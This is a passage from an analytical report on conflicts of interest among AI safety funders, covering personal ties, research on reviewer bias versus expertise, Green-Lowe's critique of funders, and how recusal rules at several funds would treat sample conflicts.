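Funders also lose staff to foundations connected to AI companies. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, announced that Jacob Trefethen would lead its life sciences work. He had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, so his move had little to do with AI safety grants.

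Watney moved in the opposite direction, from IFP, a grantee, to a grantmaker. He now oversees US AI policy grants and a fund whose director, Matt Clancy, is another former IFP employee. Watney's years at IFP should help him tell a serious policy proposal from an empty one. But if IFP applies for another AI policy grant, the request will come from an organization he helped found, in the field he oversees.

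Christiano has had ties to an AI developer, its funder, a grantee and a government evaluator. In 2017 he worked as a researcher at OpenAI, advised its new funder and shared a house with that funder's director. He later founded ARC. Karnofsky took leave to help ARC, and SFF recommended $197,000 for it in 2024. Christiano then worked on evaluating AI models for the US government. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee while remaining a government adviser. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

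### When the funder helps start the project

The closest professional tie forms when a funder creates its own grantee. Coefficient Giving's AI teams now identify an important gap, look for a strong founder and help that person start an organization quickly, according to the team leader who was recruiting grantmakers in May 2026. They had closed a call for proposals to make time for this. New recruits to the leader's own team would probably spend more than half their time on such projects and the strategy behind them. The leader thought dozens of new projects were needed, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more outside auditors. Watney plans something similar for policy, where he thinks many of the necessary institutions don't exist yet.

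Suppose that the idea of testing for hidden reasoning had come from an investigator at Coefficient Giving, not from our three-person group. She persuades the lead researcher to leave a good job, introduces her to two colleagues and helps them write the $400,000 plan. Two years later the test works only on small models, and the group applies for renewal. If the investigator concludes that the idea was bad, she must admit that she led three people to spend two years of their careers on it. It's much more comfortable to conclude that the group needs more time. The lead researcher may suspect that the idea was bad too, but she would have to say so to the person who thought of it and controls her salary.

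The investigator would be a better evaluator than a stranger in some ways. She helped write the original plan, so the group couldn't change its goal without her noticing. She can also be fairly confident that the project wouldn't have existed without the grant, which outside evaluators usually can't determine.

The investigator would find it hardest to notice a mistake in the funder's own strategy. The group might build an excellent test that nobody needs, because AI companies already have better ones that they haven't published. It would have delivered everything it promised, and the report would be favorable and accurate. To find the problem, someone would have to question why the funder started the project, and neither the investigator nor the group has much incentive to do so.

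Coefficient Giving's investigators often help reshape proposals, even those that come from applicants. SFF's Recommenders have less of a stake in the projects they judge because, as far as the team leader knew, almost all of SFF's grants go to projects that applied on their own.

### Why the circle is small

Few people can judge technical AI safety research, and most of them would rather do research than evaluate it. The LTFF had trouble hiring fund managers for this reason, and Bergal wasn't convinced that people doing good research should take on grantmaking as well. So funders rely on specialists from the organizations that apply to them for grants.

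Many of these people also live near each other and trained together. Open Philanthropy listed a shared location in San Francisco among its reasons for expecting to work well with OpenAI. Mentors at programs such as MATS may later write references for the newcomers they meet there or review their applications. Shared offices presumably create similar ties.

Grantees also have few funders to choose from. Coefficient Giving, the largest, also advises dozens of other AI safety donors, so a grantee that finds a new donor may still deal with the same grantmakers. At SFF, 34 of the 88 entries on the 2025 list of recommendations were also on the 2024 list, and they accounted for about $21 million, or 61% of the money. This count allows for small changes in names and excludes parent organizations that had different projects funded in each year. The overlap isn't evidence of favoritism, since good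 organizations should get repeat grants. At least three Recommenders, including Mowshowitz, also served in both rounds.

Hiring can narrow the group further. The team leader at Coefficient Giving named four grantmakers who had joined early in their careers, and a reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. A former LTFF manager decided not to return to the fund partly because they were uneasy about money moving mainly within existing social circles, with relatively little supervision. The manager also thought the LTFF had recruited from too narrow a pool, and that a fair number of other people could do the job well with more time and support.

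Hardly anyone seems to have collected systematic data on these ties, apart from a census of grantmakers' careers. The cases above show that the ties exist but not how common they are, partly because well-known people publish more about themselves. No major AI safety funder appears to have published how often its grantmakers already know an applicant. A funder could find out by asking its investigators one extra question about every application, including those it rejects. A high figure for accepted applications alone would be hard to interpret, because in a field this small grantmakers may also know most of the people they reject.

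## Do personal ties bias grant decisions or inform them?

Even a complete count of these ties wouldn't show whether they do any harm. Suppose a grantmaker once worked with the lead researcher of our three-person group and gives its application a high score. If she does this because she likes her former colleague, the tie has biased her. But after two years of working together, she may also know that the researcher finishes projects and throws out results that don't hold up, which a stranger couldn't learn from the application. She may be both biased and well informed, so the funder may have reason both to exclude her from the decision and to involve her.

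### Telling bias from information

A tie biases a decision if it raises the score of work of equal quality. It informs a decision if it makes scores follow quality more closely, so that good work gains and weak work loses. In symbols, a grantmaker's score for a project is

score = q + b × T + e

Here q is the project's true quality, T is 1 if she has a tie to the applicants and 0 otherwise, and e is her error. The bias hypothesis is that b is above zero, and the information hypothesis is that e tends to be smaller when T is 1.

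The table shows what a funder's decisions would look like under each hypothesis. The figures are invented and assume that half of the applications are good, both among applicants with a personal tie and among those without one.

| Applicants | Good projects approved | Weak projects approved | Share of approved projects that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tie | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Tie that only biases | 70% | 50% | 58% |
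| Tie that only informs | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Tie that does both | 90% | 30% | 75% |

A critic might discover that this funder approves 60% of applications from friends and 50% of those from strangers. The approval rates would be the same whether personal ties only biased the grantmakers or also informed them. If the ties also inform them, the funder favors its friends but still chooses better among their applications than among strangers'. Strangers with good projects are then at a disadvantage, because they have a 60% chance of approval while friends with equally good projects have a 90% chance.

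To tell whether ties bias decisions or inform them, a researcher has to know who applied, including rejected applicants, and which applicants had ties. They also need a measure of each project's quality that doesn't depend on the grantmaker's opinion or on the grant itself. Because good researchers tend to know more people, the data should include some ties that arose for reasons unrelated to quality. No AI safety funder has published data like this, but some studies of science funding come close.

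### Affiliated applicants in Sweden

The best-known study, *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997), covers 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1995. The council released its reviewers' scores only after a court ruled that they were official documents. The study compares each applicant's score for scientific competence, from 0 to 4, with their "impact points", a count of their papers weighted by how often other researchers cited each paper's journal.

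Applicants affiliated with a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than others of the same sex with similar publications. An applicant without such a tie needed 67 more impact points to make up the difference (95% confidence interval 29 to 105), and the average applicant had 40 in total. The study became famous for finding that women needed 64 more impact points than men to get the same score.

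The council didn't let reviewers score applicants they were affiliated with, so the bonus came from the other reviewers. Wennerås and Wold concluded that these supposedly neutral reviewers were compensating for the missing score. That may be right, but the study can't exclude the information hypothesis. It measured applicants' past publications but not their later achievements, and the other reviewers may have known something true about the applicants that their publications didn't show. The result also depends on only about 14 people, because about one applicant in eight had a tie.

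In 2008 Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the analysis on about 280 later applications for Swedish medical grants, adjusting for stricter committees and for fields in which researchers cite each other more. This time women scored about 10% higher than men, but applicants of either sex who were affiliated with a reviewer still received a bonus of about 15%. This makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but leaves the same doubt about what the reviewers knew.

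### Hometowns and shared grants in China

Some ties carry very little information about research. Raymond Fisman and three colleagues (2018) studied elections to the Chinese Academies of Sciences and Engineering, where fellowship is among the highest honors for a Chinese scientist. Candidates from the same hometown as a member of the selection committee were 39% more likely to be elected. The whole advantage arose when the committee met in person. Among those elected, fellows with a hometown tie were half as likely as the others to have a high-impact publication. If committee members had used the tie to spot hidden talent, the fellows with ties should have been at least as good as the others.

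A newer study, *Connections and Scientific Grants* (Hu and Huang, 2022), looks at people who have worked together and so might know each other's abilities. It collected the names of about 9,000 panelists at China's main funder of basic research, the National Natural Science Foundation, and counted people as connected if they had taken part in the same grant before. Because panelists rotate, the study could compare how a panelist's contacts did in years when the panelist was serving and in years when the panelist wasn't. The contacts were the same people throughout, so their general ability can't explain a difference.

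The panelist's contacts won 37% more grants in the years the panelist served. Adjusting for the type of grant reduces this to about 11%. With that adjustment, people who had shared at least two grants with the panelist won 18% more, and those who had shared only one won 8% more. The foundation usually published panelists' names after the panels had met, so applicants had little chance to time their applications.

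After winning their grants, researchers with ties to panelists published about as many papers as those without. But they were first author on 9% fewer papers, and those papers received 15% fewer citations. Hu and Huang found that the connected researchers' publications were also weaker before the grants, and concluded that favoritism was the most likely explanation. They had no data on rejected applications, so they couldn't test whether panelists chose well among their own contacts.

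### How Li separated bias from expertise

The economist Danielle Li did have data on rejected applications. She studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, where committees of about 30 scientists score applications for grants averaging $1.7 million.

Li first models a committee that takes advice from one reviewer. The committee can't see how good a project is and could spend the money on something else worth U. The reviewer knows more about the project's quality, but gets a private benefit, B, if a project close to his own work is funded. He therefore recommends any such project whose expected quality is above U − B.

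Suppose the quality of these projects is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the reviewer sees it exactly, and U is 60. An unbiased reviewer recommends every project above 60, and those projects average 80. A reviewer with a bias of 20 recommends every project above 40. Those average 70, which is still above U, so the committee should follow his recommendations. If his bias is greater than 40, the projects he recommends average less than 60, and the committee does better to ignore him, even though his excellent projects then go unfunded. So a funder should accept a limited amount of bias in exchange for knowledge.

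*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), a draft of a later article by Li, examined 93,558 NIH applications from 1992 to 2005 to measure how large the bias is. Li counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She couldn't use friendship or collaboration because NIH rules bar coauthors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on each other's applications.

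Li measured the quality of applications by later citations. Applicants for these grants have often nearly finished the research they propose, so many publish it even if the NIH turns them down. Li searched for papers by each applicant that matched the title of the proposal and appeared within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. She counted how often other researchers cited these papers, which gave her the same measure for funded and rejected applications.

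Better scientists get more citations from everyone, including reviewers, so Li also had to separate the effect of ties from the effect of ability. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years and assess most of the applications, and temporary members, who have less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent and temporary members had similar scientific records, so a citation from either was an equally good sign of quality.

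In simplified form, she estimated

chance of funding = a × (number of related permanent members) + c × (quality, if any permanent member is related) + d × quality + controls

The coefficient a measures bias, because it is the amount by which a personal tie raises an applicant's chances at every level of quality. The coefficient c measures expertise, or how much more closely funding follows quality when someone influential knows the area.

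In the raw data, each additional related permanent member was associated with a 3.3 percentage point increase in the chance of funding, which averaged 21.4%. The increase fell to 0.7 points when Li compared similar applicants with the same total number of ties, so differences between applicants explained almost four-fifths of the apparent advantage. About 0.5 of the remaining 0.7 points was bias, which helped an applicant as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would.

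There was also clear evidence that ties bring expertise, since funding tracked a project's future citations more closely when the applicant had a tie to a permanent member. An extra 100 citations went with a 1.09-percentage-point higher chance of funding with such a tie, and 0.67 points without one. On these estimates, replacing a tie to a temporary member with a tie to a permanent one raises the chance of funding by about half a point for a project that nobody will cite, and by about 1.75 points for one that will earn 300 citations.

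Li then calculated what would have happened if the committees had treated applicants related to permanent members as unrelated. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations. The published version, Li (2017), *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

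This net gain is small, and the bias can still do harm. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded* (2017), Li warned that a field that looks like an old boys' club may put off students from minorities or rural institutions. She told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that scientists who expect reviewers to be biased against them may put less effort into their research and applications. Neither effect would show up in a comparison of people who did apply.

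The quality of the committee mattered more than the ties. In a quarter to a third of committees, better applications, as measured by future citations, had a lower chance of funding, perhaps because these committees favored something else, such as new investigators.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) describes a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose expertise was closer to the applicant's judged more harshly. Specialists can see flaws that others miss. If these reviewers are harsh when they don't know whose work they are reading, the favor they show elsewhere may have more to do with the person than with the subject.

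### The case for relying on connected people

Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving* made Open Philanthropy's case for accepting personal ties. Karnofsky argued that a funder hoping for a few huge successes should, like a venture capitalist, be willing to back ideas that most experts doubt. In his view, understanding such an idea usually takes deep involvement in its field, and anyone that involved will know the people who work there. If a program officer is one of the few people who see an idea's value, the best grantees may well be people she often sees socially. He therefore did not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles, though he acknowledged the danger of insular thinking.

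Unusual ideas also need an advocate. Suppose five managers score an application on the ARM Fund's scale from -5 to +5. One knows the work well and gives it a 5, and the other four give it a 1. The average is 1.8, below the fund's threshold of about 2.5 to 3, so the application fails unless the first manager changes the others' minds. An applicant with a good but unusual idea may have no advocate if none of the managers know them.

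Personal ties can also make an investigation more candid. In a 2022 discussion of how the LTFF handled policy applications, the manager who assigned them explained why she had given one to Oliver Habryka, the manager most skeptical of policy work. The applicant was well known in the community, and she expected such people to be more open to blunt questions about whether their plans would work. She thought the same questions might put off potential allies among other applicants.

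These arguments are strongest when the connected person supplies facts that others can examine. A committee can use "She dropped two of her own results last year when they didn't replicate" even if it comes from a friend, but "I trust her completely" is harder to use because the committee can't tell how much of it is friendship. At SFF, one enthusiast can be enough to win a grant, and a friend is the person most likely to be enthusiastic.

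The approach in *Hits-based Giving* also makes mistakes hard to detect. Karnofsky expected outsiders to often see a good grant of this kind as overconfident and the product of an echo chamber. They would presumably say the same about a bad grant made by a group of friends who had persuaded each other. A funder that expects criticism in both cases learns little from being criticized, so it has to judge each of the critics' arguments.

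### Overlooked outsiders and shared blind spots

Outsiders are at a disadvantage when grantmakers know more about insiders. A grantmaker who can judge her friends accurately and strangers only roughly will sensibly prefer a friend she knows to be good to a stranger who might be better. She isn't biased in the sense of the formula above, but the stranger still loses out. The stranger can't easily correct this, because getting to know grantmakers takes time and often means moving to the San Francisco area.

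The 2022 discussion of the LTFF began with a complaint of this sort. The applicant knew of five groups whose plans for policy work had seemed competent but were rejected by the LTFF, though one group later got money elsewhere. A senior person in the community had told the applicant that funders tended to back new policy projects only if very senior, trusted people ran them. Habryka answered that policy grants looked rarer than they were because nearly all policy applicants asked the LTFF not to publish a writeup. Since the rejected plans aren't public either, outsiders can't tell whether the fund missed good projects or avoided bad ones.

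Friends may also agree too easily, even when neither is doing the other a favor. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna et al., 2018) analyzed reviews of almost 8,000 neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, which asks reviewers to judge only whether the work is scientifically valid. Reviewers still gave higher scores to authors who were closer to them in the coauthor network, by about 0.11 points on a four-point scale for each step. The difference persisted between distant and very distant reviewers, who had little reason to help the author either way. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore believed that it came mostly from schools of thought. People close to each other in the network tend to share methods and assumptions, and to find the same things convincing.

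For a funder, this kind of agreement is harder to handle than favoritism. Our grantmaker and her former colleague may have learned from the same mentor that testing for hidden reasoning is the most urgent problem in the field. If the mentor is wrong, they will both be wrong, and a second grantmaker from the same circle will probably confirm the mistake. Removing the former colleague from the decision would not help much. The funder would need someone who had learned to think about the problem outside that circle.

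References that applicants choose have a similar weakness. The Swiss National Science Foundation has let applicants nominate reviewers, and *Potential bias in peer review of grant applications* found that these reviewers gave higher scores than those the foundation picked. Adjusting for other differences barely changed the gap.

### Green-Lowe's critique

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe argued that AI safety funders were making worse decisions because their staff came from a single community and used no formal criteria. He led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied for AI safety legislation in Washington. Open Philanthropy, Longview, the LTFF, SFF and Macroscopic Ventures had all declined to fund CAIP, and it had run out of money to pay its staff. He also argued that funders should spend much more on political advocacy and less on research, so he and CAIP stood to gain if the funders agreed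 with him.

Green-Lowe checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of the AI safety grantmaking staff at these five funders. He found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a conventional foundation before joining the field. One person had spent a decade in a senior role at a mainstream charity, probably in fundraising. Three had led teams or done front-line work at mainstream nonprofits for a few years, and two had briefly held other jobs at such organizations. Everyone else had learned grantmaking within the effective altruism community or had no earlier grantmaking experience. Longview employed someone who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade, but that person worked on a cause other than AI safety.

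In an earlier census of the funders' teams, he had found four people with a background in academic-style research for every political advocate. He suspected that grantmakers were more comfortable funding research, and that friendly relations with researchers might subtly bias them.

Green-Lowe's second charge was that the funders didn't score applications against written criteria. As evidence, he published CAIP's rejections. Open Philanthropy told him that it respected CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills. It also said CAIP's lobbying record wasn't strong enough to meet an especially high bar for advocacy groups of its legal type. Money for these groups is scarce because donations to them get less favorable tax treatment. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for AI governance grants, including the applicant's track record and theory of change, but it applied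 them "holistically", and Green-Lowe could find traces of only three in the email. Longview wrote that AI policy had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. One SFF Recommender admitted to mostly deferring to people in Washington.

Green-Lowe proposed that funders adopt scoring rubrics like those he had used for five years while running competitions for homelessness grants. A rubric lists what the funder wants, assigns points to each item and states what earns them. In those competitions, a housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored items that could not be counted, and the scores were public. Under his proposal, AI safety grantmakers could still overrule the total if they explained why in writing. He estimated that the system would cost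 Open Philanthropy about $600,000 a year, or about half a percent of what it gave to AI governance.

He sent the five funders a draft a week before publication. Several people corrected details, but he thought none of the corrections affected the main argument. When he asked an LTFF manager about formal criteria, the manager replied that neither the LTFF nor any other functional fund had them, and that the LTFF deliberately included people with different principles. Another LTFF manager had once liked the idea of estimating how many millionths of the risk of catastrophe each project would remove, but later concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgment. A third grantmaker worried that applicants would game explicit targets, for example by holding many pointless meetings with congressional staff.

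Green-Lowe's stake in the matter is a reason to check his evidence, and much of it can be checked. Anyone can repeat the census from public profiles, though people may disagree about who counts as an insider. The LTFF manager's reply confirms that at least one fund had no formal criteria.

The rejection emails are much weaker evidence. They show what funders told an unsuccessful applicant, which may be far less than Longview and Open Philanthropy wrote internally. The two other applicants whose complaints he cites were also disappointed with Open Philanthropy, so he has no comparison with groups it funded generously.

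His figures also don't show that grantmakers favored researchers because the researchers resembled them. He estimates that US AI governance as a whole had three researchers for every advocate, so researchers made up 75% of the field, close to their 80% share of the grantmaking teams. He may be right that both groups have the wrong mix, but that is a question of strategy, and counting researchers and advocates can't answer it.

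An LTFF manager had worked at CAIP until February 2024, and the LTFF rejected CAIP's application the next month. Green-Lowe reports that this manager thought political advocacy was generally unpromising and wasn't impressed by CAIP's results. It isn't clear what part the manager played in the decision. A former employee's low opinion might reflect bias, if they had parted on bad terms, or it might be the best information the fund had. Green-Lowe asked several times for a detailed explanation and never got one, so he couldn't respond to the criticism.

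A rubric would have helped him there, because the fund would have had to say what results it wanted, but it would do less about bias. A grantmaker who likes an applicant can give four points out of five for "track record" as easily as she can recommend the grant, unless the rubric defines what four points require. Writing that definition is simple for apartments but very hard for influence on Congress. Green-Lowe himself argues that people in AI governance get almost no feedback about which projects work, and whoever wrote the rubric would have the same problem. Even so, a rubric makes a grantmaker ask the same questions about friends and strangers, and if she scores each item before discussing the application, colleagues can see where her scores for a friend differ from their own.

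### What carries over to AI safety

Li's result suggests that connected reviewers do slightly more good than harm, but it may not apply to AI safety funders. The ties she studied were citations, and the NIH had already excluded colleagues and coauthors. The ties between AI safety grantmakers and grantees include former jobs, shared houses and marriages. The Swedish and Chinese studies of professional affiliation and shared grants are closer to this, and they found favoritism without any sign of better choices. But they weren't well designed to detect better choices, so they don't show that personal knowledge is worthless.

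AI safety funders also have fewer people to correct a mistake. At the NIH, a reviewer who likes an applicant's work is one of about 30 people at the meeting. At Coefficient Giving and the LTFF, a single investigator has usually handled each application. If that investigator has a personal tie to the applicant, the resulting bias and knowledge probably both affect the decision by much more than the half a percentage point Li found.

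Nobody could simply repeat Li's study in AI safety. She could judge rejected applicants because they had often nearly finished their research before applying. Without money for salaries, our three researchers would not have produced their test, so there would be nothing to evaluate. Citations would also be a poor measure of quality, because many would come from the same small circle as the grantmakers, and private policy advice is not cited.

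The LTFF also receives too few applications to reveal a bias as small as the one Li measured. In its busiest year it received 878 applications and funded 30% of them. If half of the applicants had known a manager, a difference in approval rates of less than about six percentage points could easily have been due to chance. Six points is more than ten times the bias Li measured, and separating bias from information would take even more data.

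Funders could still learn something from a cheaper test. Two managers, one who knows the applicant and one who doesn't, could score the same application before discussing it. Two years later, a specialist with no connection to either could judge the work without seeing their scores. After about a hundred grants, the funder could check whether the managers who knew the applicants had predicted the results more accurately or only scored more generously. The test wouldn't cover rejected projects, but it would provide more evidence than any AI safety funder has published so far.

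## When must a grantmaker with a conflict step aside?

Until a funder runs such a test, it has to write its rules without knowing whether its grantmakers' ties mostly inform their decisions or mostly bias them. The usual remedy for a serious conflict is recusal, or stepping aside from the decision. But a grantmaker investigates an application, argues for or against it, votes on it and answers colleagues' questions about the applicants. A funder can forbid some of these activities and allow others, so two funders with recusal rules may treat the same conflict very differently.

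### Four sets of rules

Coefficient Giving requires everyone who investigates or recommends grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and to update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, sources of financial support, former employers, and mentors or mentees. The legal team reviews the list and recommends a remedy based on how serious the conflict is, how biased the decision might be or look, and whether anyone else could reasonably review the grant. The mildest remedy is to tell the other people who have to approve the grant. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer evaluate it, and the strongest is to remove the investigator from the grant.

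The public summary of this policy is undated, but it uses the name the funder adopted in November 2025. Earlier that year, when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy, its website had an almost identical summary. In that version, the legal team drew up a "material conflicts" list, and the investigator had to take certain steps as a result. The current version omits the list but still refers to required steps, so the practice may not have changed much.

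A newer section generally discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, and suggests they attend as observers instead. This is a big change from 2017, when a board seat for Open Philanthropy's executive director was a central part of its grant to OpenAI.

Neither version lists a relationship that always leads to recusal. Both are more specific about gifts, requiring staff to disclose any worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse.

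The LTFF tried to be much more specific. In *Request for Feedback*, Habryka (2020) published a draft policy he had written with the other managers and some staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The managers expected to make many grants to people they already knew, so they wanted few conflicts to bar a manager from voting. Under the draft, only three kinds of tie were enough to require recusal: a current romantic or sexual relationship, one that had ended less than a year ago, and a close family relationship. A manager could still vote on an application from a housemate, a close friend or a less recent former partner, but had to disclose the tie.

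The draft set numerical thresholds for some of these ties. Close friends were people who had spent about four hours a month together over the past year, alone or in small groups. A past relationship was substantial if it lasted more than two weeks or three dates. A collaboration counted if it involved at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours of work.

Precise rules can still have gaps. Under the draft, a manager could vote on a grant to her partner's employer as long as she disclosed the tie. So the grantmaker whose husband works for our three-person group might not have had to step aside, even though his salary depended on her decision. Whether she had to would depend on whether the fund counted him as a grantee or only as an employee. A separate policy on financial and professional ties, which the draft supplemented, might also have applied to this case.

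EA Funds later adopted a stricter internal policy, and Jonas Vollmer, who was running it at the time, posted what he called a beta version. The policy covers any relationship that could seriously bias a manager's judgment or appear to, including close friendships, close working relationships and shared housing. The manager tells the fund's chair about the conflict but doesn't have to say what kind of relationship it is. This makes it easier to declare an embarrassing conflict, but harder for the chair to judge how serious it is.

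By default, the manager then takes no part in discussing the grant or voting on it, and gives up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues can write freely. Those colleagues can still ask the manager for information or an opinion, as they would ask any other reference. If nobody else at the fund can evaluate the application, EA Funds tries to pass it to another good grantmaker. If that fails, it prefers an evaluation by someone with a conflict to none, but the chair and the executive director have to discuss the case first.

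SFF leaves the decision to the Recommenders. According to Mowshowitz's account of the 2021 round, they looked through the applications, declared their conflicts and voted on them at their first meeting. They voted again if a new conflict came up. A Recommender with a conflict could not fund the applicant and stayed out of the discussion except to answer questions. In the forum discussion *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, another past participant recalled disclosure and conflict-of-interest policies but gave no details.

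Voting lets the people who know the declared facts decide together. But they may have conflicts of their own, and colleagues who hope for lenient treatment may be reluctant to be strict with each other.

### Three conflicts under each set of rules

The table shows how each set of rules would treat three grantmakers. One is considering an application from her current partner. Another shares a house with an applicant who works in a field that nobody else at the fund understands. The third is a close friend of an applicant. "Judgment" marks the cases where the rules don't give a definite answer.

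| Applicant | Coefficient Giving, current policy | LTFF draft, 2020 | EA Funds, later internal policy | SFF practice, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current partner | Judgment: she must disclose, and the legal team picks a remedy | She doesn't vote | She doesn't vote or join the discussion, but can answer questions | Judgment: the Recommenders vote, and if they find a conflict she can't fund the applicant |
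| Housemate in a field only she understands | Judgment: the lack of another reviewer may lead to a milder remedy | She can vote but must disclose | Judgment: another grantmaker takes the case if possible, and otherwise she may evaluate it | Judgment: if the Recommenders find a conflict, she can only answer questions |
| Close friend | Judgment: she must disclose, and the legal team picks a remedy | She can vote but must disclose | By default she steps aside, but she can still give input | Judgment: the Recommenders vote |

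These funders would probably all stop someone from approving a grant to her own partner. In 2020, EA Funds still let a manager vote on a grant to a close friend, but it later changed its policy to keep her out of the discussion.

The housemate is the hardest case because both bias and recusal could do serious harm. If nobody else understands the field, nobody can notice that the grantmaker has been too generous. But if she steps aside, the fund may have to reject a good project because nobody left can judge it. Coefficient Giving reasonably considers whether other reviewers are available, but this may leave the investigator with the most control where colleagues are least able to check her. EA Funds handles this better by looking for another grantmaker first. It used a housemate with rare expertise as one of its examples, and concluded that it might make the grant anyway after consulting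 the executive director or the trustees.

### The 2020 argument over recusal

Several readers thought Habryka's draft was too lax. One wanted managers to recuse themselves over close friendships and active collaborations, and to disclose ordinary friendships. Another couldn't imagine judging a housemate, a close friend or a partner's boss objectively, and doubted that people in general could.

Someone else objected that chief executives often make sensible decisions about whether to move or fire people they are close to. That is true, but a chief executive will notice the harm that an incompetent friend usually does to the company, while a grantmaker may never find out that a friend they funded is incompetent.

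Habryka argued for keeping recusal rare mainly on practical grounds. For most grants, only one or two managers knew enough about the project and the people to assess them, and those managers were also the most likely to have a conflict. All the fund's managers worked part-time, and the whole group couldn't realistically spend more than an hour on each grant. In his experience, when the best-informed manager stepped aside, usually nobody else argued for the grant, so it was much less likely to be made. If the others did approve it, they would mostly be relying on the recused manager's judgment. He thought this would make the fund less accountable, because the votes would no longer show who had actually assessed the project.

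Suppose five managers score a project on the ARM Fund's scale, which runs from -5 to +5 with a funding threshold of 2.5. One shares a house with the applicant, knows the project well and gives it a 5. The other four know little about it and give it a 2. The average is 2.6, so the fund approves it. If the housemate doesn't vote, the average is 2 and the fund rejects the project, even though nobody has learned anything bad about it.

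Now suppose she gives up her vote but tells the others how good the project is, and each of them raises their score to 3. The average rises by a full point to 3, compared with the 0.6 points her vote had added, and the project passes easily. Habryka was right that a recused manager can still effectively make the decision.

But the other managers would have relied on the housemate's account even if she had kept her vote. Habryka himself says that one person investigated most LTFF grants while the others provided basic oversight. If she both recommends the project and votes for it, the average rises to 3.4, so recusal reduces her influence, though she still has a lot.

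Habryka's critics saw few disadvantages in recusal. The other managers could still vote for the grant, and the recused manager could still tell them what she knew. The other managers would also have to investigate the application more carefully, which Habryka wanted for grants with conflicts anyway. One critic thought this kind of recusal was too weak, because the rule would achieve nothing if the recused manager's opinion still decided the matter. The critic compared it with the US Supreme Court, where a justice who steps aside takes no part in the debate or the vote, and wanted the other managers to research the application themselves.

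Recusal would work well if another manager could understand the project after a few more hours of reading. If one in ten of the 878 applications in the LTFF's busiest year had involved a serious conflict, and a new investigator had needed three extra hours for each, recusal would have taken about 260 hours. That is roughly a tenth of the 2,400 hours the managers might have had, which is a lot but probably manageable. The fund could have saved some of this time by using recusal only for applications with a reasonable chance of success.

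Extra hours help less when the work is very technical. A manager who specializes in policy can't learn enough about the inner workings of AI models in an afternoon to judge a difficult project. The fund would then need an outside specialist. Critics who called the costs minimal paid too little attention to this case. Habryka's argument is strongest here, but it better supports an exception for rare expertise than a general rule that close friends can vote.

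Habryka also worried that if recusal makes a grant less likely, it discourages applicants from working with grantmakers and grantmakers from getting to know promising groups. He was probably right. But without recusal, applicants have a reason to make friends with grantmakers, and those who live far away or dislike networking lose out. It may be fair for recusal to put a grantmaker's friends at some disadvantage if the friendship has already made their applications more likely to succeed.

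The LTFF was already using a compromise. If the only managers who strongly favored a grant had a weak conflict, the fund looked for more references and other outside evidence but usually still counted their votes. Habryka considered giving such votes less weight. In the example above, counting the housemate's 5 at half weight would reduce the average from 2.6 to 2.3, so the project would not be funded. But nobody knows whether half is the right weight, and Habryka feared that writing such details into the policy would mean changing it whenever the managers changed how they voted. The extra references seem more useful, because they may help the managers judge whether the housemate's high score is justified.

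Other readers suggested an outside board to decide difficult cases. Habryka was wary of adding boards whose members had no real stake in the decisions and little time to think about them. One reader thought even a board with little time could help by catching the worst mistakes. Another suggested choosing managers with fewer ties to the San Francisco Bay Area, so that the fund would face fewer conflicts. Habryka answered that he was then the only manager who lived there, but he still expected that requiring recusal for friendship would often leave only one manager to vote.

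They also disagreed about how explicit a policy should be. Habryka's draft discussed sexual relationships, drug use and a partner's other partners, and some readers thought this would put donors off. He defended the detail by pointing to abuses of power he had observed in effective altruism and elsewhere. He wrote that more than half of the clearest cases had grown out of romantic relationships, and that the institutions' general policies had done basically nothing about them. Most of these cases were at least partly confidential, so readers couldn't check his figure. But a rule that mentions only "close relationships" makes it easier for someone to decide that it doesn't cover a brief affair.

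The later EA Funds policy mostly followed the critics. It made recusal the default for friends and housemates, and kept the recused manager out of both the discussion and the vote. It made an exception for rare expertise, which Habryka had worried about losing. His argument about time will be weaker at the Transformative AI Fund, because its full-time staff should find it easier to hand an application to a colleague.

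### Two Recommenders and their own institute

Two of the Main Track's Recommenders in SFF's 2025 round, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, led MIRI, so MIRI's grant in that round shows what a recusal rule can and can't prevent. MIRI announced in 2023 that Bourgon was its chief executive and Soares its president, and they held the same positions in December 2024 (*Our Team*) and in 2026 (*Team*).

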